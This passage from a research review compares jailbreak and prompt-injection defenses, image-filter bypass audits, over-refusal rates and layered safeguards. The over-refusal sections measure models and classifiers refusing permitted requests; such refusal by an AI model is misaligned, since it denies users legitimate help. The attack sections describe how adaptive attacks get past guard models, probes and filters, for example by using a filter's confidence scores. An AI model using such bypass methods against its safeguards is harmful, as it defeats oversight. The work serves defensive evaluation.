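| Paraphrase | Prompt | 0.7 | 33.2 | 41.5 |
| JBShield | Model's activations | 3.6 | 87.6 | 11.0 |
| Aligner | Finished answer | 4.2 | 16.4 | 93.5 |
| Intention Analysis | Prompt | 4.2 | 32.4 | 15.7 |
| SafeProbing | Generation | 5.1 | 6.4 | 15.5 |
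| PARDEN | Finished answer | 5.3 | 17.6 | 123.3 |
| Goal Prioritization | Prompt | 6.2 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
| Self-Reminder | Prompt | 6.4 | 22.0 | 14.7 |
| Robust Aligned | Prompt | 6.7 | 100.0 | 30.9 |
| RPO | Prompt | 10.0 | 57.2 | 149.7 |
| SafeDecoding | Generation | 17.6 | 6.4 | 14.6 |
| Self-evaluation | Model's own check | 17.8 | 5.2 | 14.4 |
| SmoothLLM | Prompt | 20.0 | 10.0 | 59.3 |
| ICD | Prompt | 20.2 | 7.2 | 13.3 |
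| Erase-and-Check | Prompt | 21.1 | 46.8 | 19.2 |

Prompt Guard's perfect score is meaningless because it also rejected every harmless prompt. This probably resulted from the test setup rather than the guard itself, because Prompt Guard and WildGuard together rejected only 1.2 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts in Luo and Han's test.

SafeDecoding and self-evaluation each cut attack success roughly in half without adding refusals. They are effectively tied, with a difference of one successful attack in 450. SafeDecoding's results varied widely by attack. It stopped four of the nine attacks completely or almost completely, but one succeeded slightly more often than with no defense (44 percent versus 42).

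SafeProbing had the best balance of the group between blocking attacks and avoiding over-refusal. It looks for signs of harm in the model while the model writes its answer, and it cut attack success to 5.1 percent with no more over-refusal than SafeDecoding. The total times make its slowdown look smaller than it is, because about 8.6 seconds of each total went to choosing software tools before the model started its answer. Writing the answer took 4.3 seconds without a defense, 5.4 with SafeDecoding and 6.5 with SafeProbing.

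These rankings don't carry over to another model. Mia and colleagues repeated the XSTest part on Qwen3.5-4B, where SafeDecoding raised over-refusal from 2.4 to 15.6 percent. Self-Reminder wrongly refused 22 percent of harmless prompts on Llama but only 4.8 percent on Qwen. Even on the same Llama model, SafeDecoding left 44 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts unanswered in Howard and colleagues' earlier test at a temperature of 2, compared with 6.4 percent here.

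When a model works as an agent, blocking its final answer also doesn't block its earlier steps. Self-evaluation stopped every harmful final answer under three attacks on agents, but under one of them 94 percent of the model's plans were still unsafe.

The two studies' results disagree too much to be joined through the defenses they share. Self-Reminder reduced attack success by 18 percent in Luo and Han's test and by 81 percent in Mia and colleagues'. The figures are 2 and 71 percent for RPO and 12 and 41 percent for ICD, so these two defenses also switch order. Differences in the models, attacks and numbers of attempts could all contribute.

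### When the attacker adapts

All of these results come from attacks that were not tuned to the defense being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the success rate rose above 90 percent.

Only two of the 12 defenses address jailbreaks. RPO, the optimized prompt text, failed in 98 percent of cases, and circuit breakers failed in 100 percent. Unlike Schwinn's earlier attack on circuit breakers, this one used ordinary text, which any user can type.

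The other ten defenses address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Four of them are filters. The adapted attack got past Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor more than 90 percent of the time, and past PIGuard 71 percent of the time. These figures probably overstate the danger to a hosted service, because the attack received each filter's confidence score after every attempt and had a large computing budget. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their rates to rank defenses, because they tested each defense with the procedure from its original paper.

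In a contest, more than 500 human participants collectively defeated every defense in a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of those scenarios.

Smaller studies of prompt injection also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defense with the strongest adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones.

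*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to test nine setups meant to keep a secret. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked, while an output check written in ordinary program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. A program can compare an answer with a known secret, but it has no such reference for gore or weapons advice, so the result is weak evidence of how well output checks enforce content policies.

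*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) comes closest to a fair adaptive comparison for jailbreaks. It tests seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, one at a time, using 100 harmful requests. An automated attack adapted to each safeguard except one, for which full adaptation was too resource-intensive.

| Safeguard | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| Guard model (8 billion parameters), checking prompt and answer | 3 |
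| Voting over several slightly altered copies of the prompt | 65 |
| Likelihood filter, anomaly filter, two activation probes, safety prompt | No measurable improvement |

The guard model was bypassed far less often than the other methods, but the gap depends on the attack. When another language model wrote and revised the attacks, 19 percent got past the guard, even though this attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

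One of the probes that failed had scored 0.93 at separating ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it blocked none of the attack prompts, because the attack shifted its readings into the harmless range. Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which follows the whole exchange, did much better, but only against recorded attacks that were not designed to evade it.

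### What counts as a bypass in an image

Image studies depend even more on their judges. For *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) had people label about 1,300 generated images and checked common automated judges against the labels. Only images that people rated as explicit violations counted. The table covers nudity on four services with strong filters: DALL·E 3, GPT-Image-2 and two versions of Google's Nano Banana. Each range shows the lowest and highest results among the four services.

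| Judge | Violations found (%) | Flags that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 5–24 | 17–71 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 11–77 | 23–63 |
| Q16 | 9–81 | 16–80 |
| InternVL2 | 79–95 | 19–35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed criteria | 70–91 | 51–68 |

According to the paper's introduction, NudeNet finds only 4 to 8 percent of violations on hardened services, but the paper's table gives 12 and 24 percent for two of the four. Either way, NudeNet misses most violations on these services. It found 55 percent on Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, probably because strong filters remove obvious nudity elsewhere, leaving violations that a simple classifier can't recognize.

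This matters for the comparison of guidance and concept erasure on Stable Diffusion, where NudeNet was used to detect nudity and Q16 to detect violence. NudeNet probably works better on an unfiltered model, but a method that makes nudity less obvious without removing it could still get too good a score. Q16 has the opposite problem and flags too many images. On three of the services, it flagged every image that people considered graphically violent, but about three quarters of its flags were wrong. Part of the gap between nudity and violence in the guidance results could therefore come from the classifiers.

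Kharlapenko and colleagues then reran earlier attacks, including one with a published success rate of 31 percent on DALL·E 3. In the rerun, NudeNet counted successes for 17 of 33 prompts, while the calibrated judge found 3 violations in 990 images. Comparing prompts with images exaggerates the drop, but three images can come from at most three prompts, or 9 percent. Three other attacks worked on open models about as well as their papers had reported but produced no human-confirmed violations on DALL·E 3. OpenAI may have tightened that service since the original papers, and the researchers had to reconstruct some missing prompts and code. Rescoring the same images avoids both problems, so it is stronger evidence that weak judges inflated the old rates.

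The researchers' own automated attack adapts to each service. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced at least one explicit image out of three.

| Service | By Gemini's scores (%) | Confirmed by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4 | 13.3 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-Image-2, default moderation | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Leonardo.ai, early stage of the attack only | 46.1 | 40.1 |

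GPT-Image-2 resisted attacks best on nudity, but its estimated bypass rate for graphic violence, corrected for the judge's errors, was 19 percent. Nano Banana 2's rate was similar, at 21 percent. These figures describe whole services, including their prompt checks, trained models and output filters, so they don't show which part stopped an attack.

In one experiment, researchers isolated the output filter by running an open image model, FLUX.2, behind OpenAI's moderation classifier and changing only the score at which the classifier blocks a finished image. At a permissive threshold of 0.85, three versions of earlier attacks produced violations in 2.9, 8.3 and 13.0 percent of images. At a strict threshold of 0.05, all three rates fell to zero. Retraining the attacks against the strict filter didn't help, because they succeeded too rarely to provide a training signal. The researchers' own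 attack still succeeded on about 4.8 percent of prompts, as scored by Gemini. The experiment doesn't measure how many permitted images such a strict filter would block.

The authors work for White Circle, an AI security company, which benefits from evidence that current safeguards fail. Members of the team labeled the images themselves and agreed only moderately about nudity and less about other categories, so small differences between services mean little.

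### Which results hold across studies

Guard models stop more attacks than filters based on how probable or unusual a prompt looks, under both Luo and Han's fixed attacks and Alotaibi and Ahmed's adaptive ones. Guards also stop more attacks than safety instructions in both studies, although Self-Reminder did much better in Mia and colleagues' test but also caused many more refusals. For images, strong services let through more violence than nudity in two of the three cases that Kharlapenko and colleagues measured, which fits the results for guidance.

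The text studies don't settle which method is bypassed least. Luo and Han tested dedicated output guards but no decoding methods, while Mia and colleagues tested decoding methods but no dedicated output guard such as Llama Guard. Neither varied the model's refusal training. A direct test would compare each method on the same model, at the same rate of wrongful refusals, and let the same attacker adapt to each. None of these studies does that, and none includes a system on the scale of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

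The same gap exists for images. Choi and colleagues compared guidance with concept erasure on one model but included no output filter. Kharlapenko and colleagues varied an output filter but used no guidance or erasure. An experiment that tested all three on the same current model and had people judge the results would show whether steering an image or checking it afterward is harder to bypass.

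## How often is permitted content blocked?

Most requests to a public service break no rule, so even a filter that rarely blocks permitted requests can block more of them than violations. Suppose 1,000 of one million requests violate the policy and a filter catches 95 percent of them, or 950. If it also flags 0.05 percent of the 999,000 permitted requests, or about 500, about a third of its flags are wrong. If it flags 1 percent of permitted requests, or 9,990, about nine in ten flags are wrong.

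Let $p$ be the share of requests that violate the policy, $r$ the share of violations the filter catches and $f$ the share of permitted requests it flags. The proportion of flags that are wrong is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + rp}$$

In the example, half the flags are wrong when $f$ is about 0.095 percent. The rarer the violations, the lower $f$ must be to keep half the flags correct. If only 10 requests in a million were violations, 98 percent of the flags from a filter with an $f$ of 0.05 percent would be wrong. Anthropic's weapons classifiers refuse about 0.05 percent of real queries. Real attempts to build such weapons are presumably very rare, so most of those refusals are probably mistakes.

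An average over all traffic also doesn't show how unevenly the errors are distributed. If all 500 wrong flags were on a set of 10,000 biology questions, 5 percent of those questions would be blocked, a hundred times the average rate.

### Borderline prompts and ordinary traffic

Researchers usually measure overblocking with harmless prompts that look harmful. *XSTest*, a set of 250 such prompts written by hand, showed that models often refuse because they react to particular words. *OR-Bench* extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026).

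For images, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model in *OVERT* to turn harmless but risky-sounding text requests into 4,600 image prompts. They removed near-duplicates and prompts that the model classified as harmful. They then sent each remaining prompt eight times to another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept only those it refused often enough.

This selection makes the benchmark useful for finding mistakes, but it also means the resulting rate doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. Suppose 0.5 percent of a service's permitted requests are borderline, and a filter blocks 20 percent of those and 0.01 percent of the rest. A benchmark of borderline prompts would give an overblocking rate of 20 percent, while the rate on all permitted traffic would be 0.11 percent. Both figures would be correct, but converting one into the other requires knowing how common borderline requests are, which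 usually only the provider can measure.

Refusals are also hard to count. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a guard model can't detect them, because it labels a polite refusal as safe text. That paper searches for typical refusal phrases instead. But Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that phrase matching can overcount or undercount refusals. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, so on a mix of 7,664 harmful and harmless prompts, phrase matching put its refusal rate at 32.8 percent, compared with 20.9 percent from judge models. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational style, phrase matching gave 7.0 percent and the judge models gave 11.5 percent.

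### Results for text models

The table gives refusal percentages for five sets of prompts that their creators labeled harmless. Jordan sent the prompts to six models in August 2026 and counted a refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed that the model had refused. Opus 5 has two columns because Anthropic's classifier stopped many prompts before the model could finish an answer.

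| Benchmark | Opus 5: classifier blocked | Opus 5: model refused | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PHTest | 3.3 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| EVOREFUSE | 10.1 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4 | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
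| FalseReject | 13.0 | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between these models, but each of them still refuses at least 15 percent of the prompts in FalseReject. In Anthropic's own test of benign requests, Opus 5 refused only 0.09 percent without a system prompt. Its measured over-refusal rate is therefore more than a hundred times as high on FalseReject.

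On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier caused almost three quarters of Opus 5's failures to answer harmless prompts. A tester who recorded only whether each prompt got an answer would wrongly attribute most of those failures to the model's refusal training.

The classifier also blocked 17.4 percent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and a similar share, 16.3 percent, of the harmful prompts in another benchmark, StrongREJECT. Anthropic's classifiers target a few high-risk subjects, so they probably let through much of StrongREJECT and block harmless questions that sound related to those subjects. Some of the prompts labeled harmless may also be somewhat harmful.

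Jordan's test doesn't cover constrained decoding, but SafeDecoding's rates on XSTest in the earlier comparisons were 6 to 44 percent, well above those of any of these models.

### Results for image services

Cheng and colleagues tested five image systems on 1,800 of their harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful counterparts. They counted a missing or fully masked image as a refusal. The last column is the share of harmful prompts that led to a refusal or a harmless picture.

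| System | Harmless refused, all (%) | Harmless refused, sexual (%) | Harmless refused, violence (%) | Harmless refused, personal privacy (%) | Harmful handled safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 36.5 | 34.0 | 88.0 | 82.5 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9 | 62.0 | 86.5 | 14.5 | 62.2 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 68.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 | 57.5 |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5 | 34.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 67.4 |
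| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 19.5 |

Across systems and categories, stricter protection tended to go with more overblocking, but some systems balanced the two much better than others. Compared with either Imagen 3 or FLUX, DALL·E 3 through the API (the interface for developers) refused fewer harmless prompts and safely handled more harmful ones. The same model refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT, where Cheng and colleagues suspect OpenAI applied a stricter policy.

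Some errors had little to do with strictness. In the illegal activities category, FLUX refused 72.5 percent of the harmless prompts but only 58.4 percent of the harmful ones. In one pair of prompts about drug smuggling, systems refused a video game scene but accepted a realistic version.

These models came out in 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. OpenAI's published results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 cover adversarial prompts and don't include a comparable rate for harmless ones.

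### A block, a refusal and a changed picture

A classifier usually withholds the whole result, and the user can't change that decision by replying to the model. When the model itself refuses, the user can explain the purpose or ask for less. For example, the history teacher could say that the picture is for a lesson on the First World War.

Explanations don't always help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models on criminal law and found that they refused more often when prompts referred to legal authority. Repeating the request isn't reliable either. Jordan sent each refused harmless prompt four more times, and most refusals persisted.

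Guidance and concept erasure can instead change a permitted picture without the user being told. If the teacher asks for wounded soldiers and gets healthy ones, the service has suppressed permitted content just as it would have by returning an error message, but the picture would count as a success under OVERT's definition of a refusal. The benchmark also leaves out guidance and fine-tuning methods.

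Prompt rewriting can also lower the refusal rate without preserving what the user asked for. Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities to avoid refusals. DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT fell from 74 to 3 percent, but people judged that only 44 percent of the rewritten prompts kept the original meaning.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, come closer to measuring silent alteration. They generated images from 2,400 harmless captions with and without protection, starting from the same noise, and used CLIP to measure how similar each image was to its caption. They counted an image as over-censored if protection lowered the similarity by more than 0.1.

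By this measure, PromptGuard, which adds optimized safety text to the encoded prompt, over-censored 20 percent of harmless images on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Safe Latent Diffusion, which guides generation away from a fixed list of unwanted terms, over-censored 1 percent, partly because its protection is weak. According to one of the two image classifiers used, 78 to 88 percent of the images that harmful dialect prompts had made unsafe without protection were still unsafe with Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 1 to 9 percent with PromptGuard.

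The measure is also crude, because similarity can drop when the image is blurry or has a different layout, and might not drop by 0.1 when a picture loses only its bandages. Nobody checked the images by eye. Erasure needs a similar test, since it can make a model worse at following harmless prompts even when the usual quality scores are good.

### Why permitted neighbors suffer

Some steering methods remove a fixed "unsafe" direction from every prompt's encoding. For an encoding $e$ and an unsafe direction $u$ of length 1, the result is

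$$e' = e - (u^{\top}e)\,u$$

Suppose each encoding has two numbers and the method removes the direction $u$ = (1, 0). A prompt about a white tent, encoded as (0.1, 0.995), becomes (0, 0.995), which points in almost the same direction. A prompt about a nurse dressing a wound, encoded as (0.8, 0.6), becomes (0, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original. This second prompt is harmless, but it loses much of its meaning because that meaning lies along $u$.

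Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, examined how often permitted subjects lie this close to prohibited ones. They trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary harmless terms. It recognized 94.5 percent of new unsafe terms. It wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of ordinary terms, but 27 percent of harmless subjects such as medical emergencies, historical conflicts and combat sports.

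A single direction also can't cover a whole policy. Terms from one unsafe category spread over roughly 22 independent directions, and terms from seven categories together spread over about 187. Removing more directions covers more prohibited content but also does more damage to similar permitted content. Park and colleagues' own method therefore pairs each unsafe example with a harmless counterpart, and corrects a prompt only if it is closer to the unsafe one. Their analysis concerns text encodings, so it helps explain why a medical picture might change but doesn't measure how often this happens.

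### Dialects and identity terms

Filters also make more mistakes on some people's language than on others'. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarizes the older evidence. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers can treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity if it appears mostly in abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labeled offensive by models trained on common datasets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues reported that a toxicity service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

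*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial filters in 2024 and found similar problems. In one dataset of short social media posts, the services flagged 41 to 77 percent of the posts that people had labeled as not hateful. In another dataset, of longer comments, they flagged 3 to 58 percent of such comments. The study also compared sentences that differed only in the group they named. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score on every service, while terms for Latin American people often didn't. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

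Kim, Choi and Kim extended this work to image prompts. They used GPT-5.4 to translate standard American English prompts into five dialects and ran the prompts through several filters. The table includes NSFW-T (a small open text classifier) and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Dialect | NSFW-T: harmless flagged (%) | OpenAI: harmless flagged (%) | OpenAI: harmful caught (%) | PromptGuard: harmless images over-censored (%) |
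|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 0.2 | 30.0 | 20.2 |
| African American | 32.4 | 0.1 | 26.9 | 43.6 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 0.2 | 28.2 | 49.8 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 0.3 | 28.5 | 42.1 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 0.2 | 29.8 | 39.7 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 0.2 | 25.4 | 47.2 |

Random typos that changed the prompts' encodings as much as dialect did barely affected how many harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged, so its errors weren't simply a reaction to unfamiliar text. OpenAI's filter had no overblocking gap between dialects and standard English, but it caught few harmful prompts in standard English and even fewer in most dialects. A language model wrote the prompts and no native speakers checked them, so the gaps for real users may differ.

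Dialect and explicit identity can also have opposite effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that language models answered more guardedly when users stated a minority identity than when they wrote in dialect. The paper attributes this to safety training that reacts to keywords, though this is an interpretation.

### Women's bodies and art

Nudity filters have trouble with art because the difference between art and pornography depends partly on context. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers on 3,173 nudes from an online art collection and 143 contemporary works that platforms had already censored.

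| Classifier | Art collection flagged (%) | Female nudes flagged (%) | Male nudes flagged (%) | Censored works flagged (%) | Pornography caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.0 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 34.7 | 95.8 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.8 | 35.0 | 35.7 | 47.9 | 94.7 |
| Private Detector | 7.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 21.5 | 72.2 |

Private Detector flagged the fewest artworks, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was mostly just more permissive. Two of the classifiers flagged female nudes more often than male ones. All three flagged the same 81 works, 75 of which show a woman. That figure exaggerates the bias, because the art collection has about four times as many female nudes as male ones.

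Image generators make similar errors. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, sent 161 prompts to five services, on subjects including women's health, body size and artistic nudity. The services blocked about 24 percent of the attempts. Among the prompts about appearance, they most often blocked those for an obese person and a person with severe acne, though no published guideline listed either as prohibited. Other blocks correctly enforced the services' rules, since OpenAI and Midjourney prohibited even non-explicit nudity at the time.

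Neither audit measured how filters treat medical photographs, so the 27 percent error rate on terms near the boundary is only indirect evidence of a problem there.

### Do newer filters narrow the gaps?

Larger guard models are better at telling hateful text from harmless text, but not in every language. Sabadin and colleagues gave five open systems harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to reject it. In English, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 41 percent of them, and the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 26 percent. PolyGuard, another recent guard model, flagged 61 percent, more than the 53 percent flagged by a simple word list.

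The larger Qwen3Guard flagged harmless sentences least often in Hindi written in Latin letters, at 20 percent. But it missed 77 percent of the implicit hate there, compared with 9 percent in English. Judged only by false flags, it would appear to treat Hindi speakers best. The guards were built to check requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.

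Writing the exception into the policy has a limited effect. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed. Members of those groups had judged whether each use was friendly or derogatory. The systems' agreement with these judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and was lowest for a slur reclaimed by Black communities. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use.

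Adding definitions to the prompt improved some systems and made others worse. The explanations changed more reliably than the decisions, because the models repeated the new definitions whichever way they decided. ShieldGemma improved most after Chance and Chang added a sentence permitting reclaimed slurs. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 on derogatory ones, so it became more likely to miss real abuse.

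The audits covered systems of the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation, not gpt-oss-safeguard or the reasoning monitors in current products, which might handle context better. There is stronger evidence that more varied training data helps, at least for a small classifier. When Kim, Choi and Kim trained one only on standard English, its false flag rate on dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1 percent of the training examples were in dialect, the gap was at most 0.12 points. Those examples came from the same machine translations as the test, which probably made the problem easier to fix.

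### When overblocking may be worth it

Providers can reasonably accept many wrong blocks if a missed violation could do enormous harm. Let $H$ be the harm from a violation that gets through and $C$ the cost of a wrong block. The filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of permitted requests stopped 950 violations and 9,990 harmless requests, so it does more good than harm if

$$950\,H > 9{,}990\,C$$

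or if $H$ is more than about 10.5 times $C$. A provider could easily conclude that help with a biological weapon exceeds that ratio by a huge margin, even though nine in ten flags are wrong. The strictest filters at Anthropic and OpenAI accordingly cover subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. There is still a limit, since Anthropic considered its prototype unusable when it refused 44 percent of traffic.

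The calculation's accuracy depends on its estimates. Blocking an attempt doesn't necessarily prevent an attack, because a determined attacker can reword a request that an honest user would abandon. If half the people behind the 950 blocked violations eventually succeeded, the required ratio would double to 21. $C$ also varies greatly, from small for someone who is just curious to larger for a biologist whose work the filter interrupts every day. $H$ is usually far lower for insults or nudity, so a filter as strict as one for weapons would block a lot of medicine, art and ordinary speech for little benefit.

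## Do several layers protect better than one?

Several layers usually protect better than one, but often by much less than testing each layer separately would suggest. Stacking weak layers can also cause many more wrongful refusals for little added protection. A developer's choice of layers depends on whether people use the model through a hosted service or download it.

Engineers call layered protection defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that very high safety typically requires it, because no single known technique is reliable enough. Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs.

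### Misses multiply and false alarms add

Suppose two filters each miss 5 percent of violations, and either one can block an output. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25 percent ($0.05 \times 0.05$). If they miss exactly the same violations, together they still miss 5 percent, as many as one filter would alone.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two miss rates and $r$ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 for independent errors. By the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed use, the share of violations that gets past both filters is

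$$ab + r\,s_a s_b$$

where $s_a = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$ is the standard deviation of the first filter's misses and $s_b$ is the same quantity for the second.

If two layers each miss 5 percent of violations, even a modest correlation of 0.2 between their errors raises the share that both miss to 1.2 percent, almost five times the 0.25 percent expected if their errors were independent.

A second filter can also add false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of permitted outputs, the two together flag nearly 1 percent when their errors are independent and 0.5 percent when they coincide. Filters whose errors overlap therefore miss more violations but disrupt fewer harmless requests.

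If the service blocks an output only when both filters flag it, it misses more violations than one filter would but wrongly blocks fewer permitted outputs. With independent errors, the pair misses 9.75 percent of violations and wrongly blocks only 0.0025 percent of permitted outputs. Anthropic's two-stage cascade works this way.

### How far errors coincide

Layers tend to make more independent errors when they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared two external classifiers with a probe, which reads the protected model's activations. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the better external classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, while combining the two external classifiers gave only a modest improvement.

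The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1 percent of a collection of ordinary conversations, so the gain didn't come from stricter blocking. They chose each classifier's weight using the same attacks they reported results on, which favors the combinations. But giving the probe and the classifier equal weight worked almost as well, so the choice of weights probably explains little of the gain.

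OpenAI's April test of its image filters fits the same pattern. The prompt check missed 22.8 percent of violations and the output check missed 12.7 percent. If their errors had been independent, 2.9 percent of violations would have passed both checks, which is close to the measured 3.9 percent.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar contrast in checks on the actions of AI agents. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5 percent of prohibited actions, and 5.2 percent got past both. If their errors had been independent, only 1.1 percent would have. When a judge was paired with fixed text-matching rules, 1.3 percent got past both, close to the rate expected from independent errors. However, fixed rules are much less useful for judging gore or harassment, and nobody in this test was trying to get past both layers.

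Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a complete stack of seven safeguards, which they had also tested one by one on Vicuna-7B. They then removed the strongest, the guard model, and attacked the other six together. This time 57 percent of harmful requests got through, compared with 65 percent for the best of the six alone. In the separate tests, 47 percent of requests had got past all six. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member.

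Some requests got through easily whichever safeguard was in place, and this explained most of the correlation between the six safeguards. Changing the mix of safeguards may therefore help less than making the model itself more likely to refuse these requests.

Adding the six weaker safeguards to the guard model lowered attack success from 3.0 to 2.3 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this test. But it raised the number of harmless prompts that went unanswered from 26 to 83 out of 100. The safeguards' separate refusals add up to only 60. The other 23 came from interactions between layers, because some safeguards change the prompt or answer that another has to handle.

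This is an extreme case, with an old model and several safeguards that did almost nothing against the attack. Luo and Han's combinations of guard models did much better in the earlier comparison. Still, a developer can't estimate how well a stack of safeguards will perform by testing each one separately.

### Guidance on a model with an erased concept

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that guidance often adds little once a developer has erased the concept from an image model. The two methods seem complementary because guidance acts on the sampler and erasure acts on the weights.

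This is because erasure and negative prompts can both depend on the model's response to the same words. A negative prompt has an effect only if the model's prediction for "nudity" differs from its prediction without a prompt. If erasure has removed most of that difference, the negative prompt has little to subtract, but the model may still be able to draw nudity in response to other inputs.

The formulas imply that a negative prompt could even backfire with ESD, though Shin and colleagues didn't test that method. In the earlier example, ESD trained the model to predict −0.1 for "nudity", compared with 0.2 without a prompt. Subtracting that difference of −0.3 pushes the prediction up, toward the erased concept.

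They tested four strengths of DUO, an erasure method that trains on pairs of safe and unsafe images. They then added Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium preset. The table shows the percentage of images that automated classifiers labeled safe, for adversarial nudity prompts and for prompts that tend to produce violence.

| Erasure strength | Nudity: erasure only | Nudity: with guidance | Nudity: with learned guidance | Violence: erasure only | Violence: with guidance | Violence: with learned guidance |
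|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 89.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| Second | 92.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Third | 71.6 | 71.6 | 98.9 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| Weakest | 44.2 | 48.4 | 93.7 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For the proposed remedy, "learned guidance," Shin and colleagues searched for a numerical encoding that still makes the erased model generate harmful images, then used it in place of the negative words. The search took about 15 minutes per model. An encoding found for one version of the erased model also worked well on the other three.

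Ordinary guidance more than tripled the share of safe images for violence at the weakest erasure setting, so "ineffective" is too strong a description. The model presumably still responded to the negative words at that setting. Part of the failure may come from the medium preset, which also did almost nothing against nudity on an unerased model in Choi and colleagues' test. But the same preset worked well with the learned encoding, which supports the explanation that the words were the main problem.

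The remedy also changes the images more. At the third erasure strength, similarity to the original model's images (1 means identical) fell from 0.77 with erasure alone to 0.63 with learned guidance added. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since removing nudity changes the picture. The developer also needs a collection of harmful images to find the encoding.

### Hosted and downloadable models

A hosted service can use every layer because its provider controls the weights, the sampler or decoder, and the filters. The provider can also change a filter for all users at once.

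A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most control over its protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety training is the only protection that still applies after release, because anyone running the model can turn off the guard models around it. They can also turn off guidance. Bundled filters still prevent accidents, deter unskilled users and give other developers something to build on.

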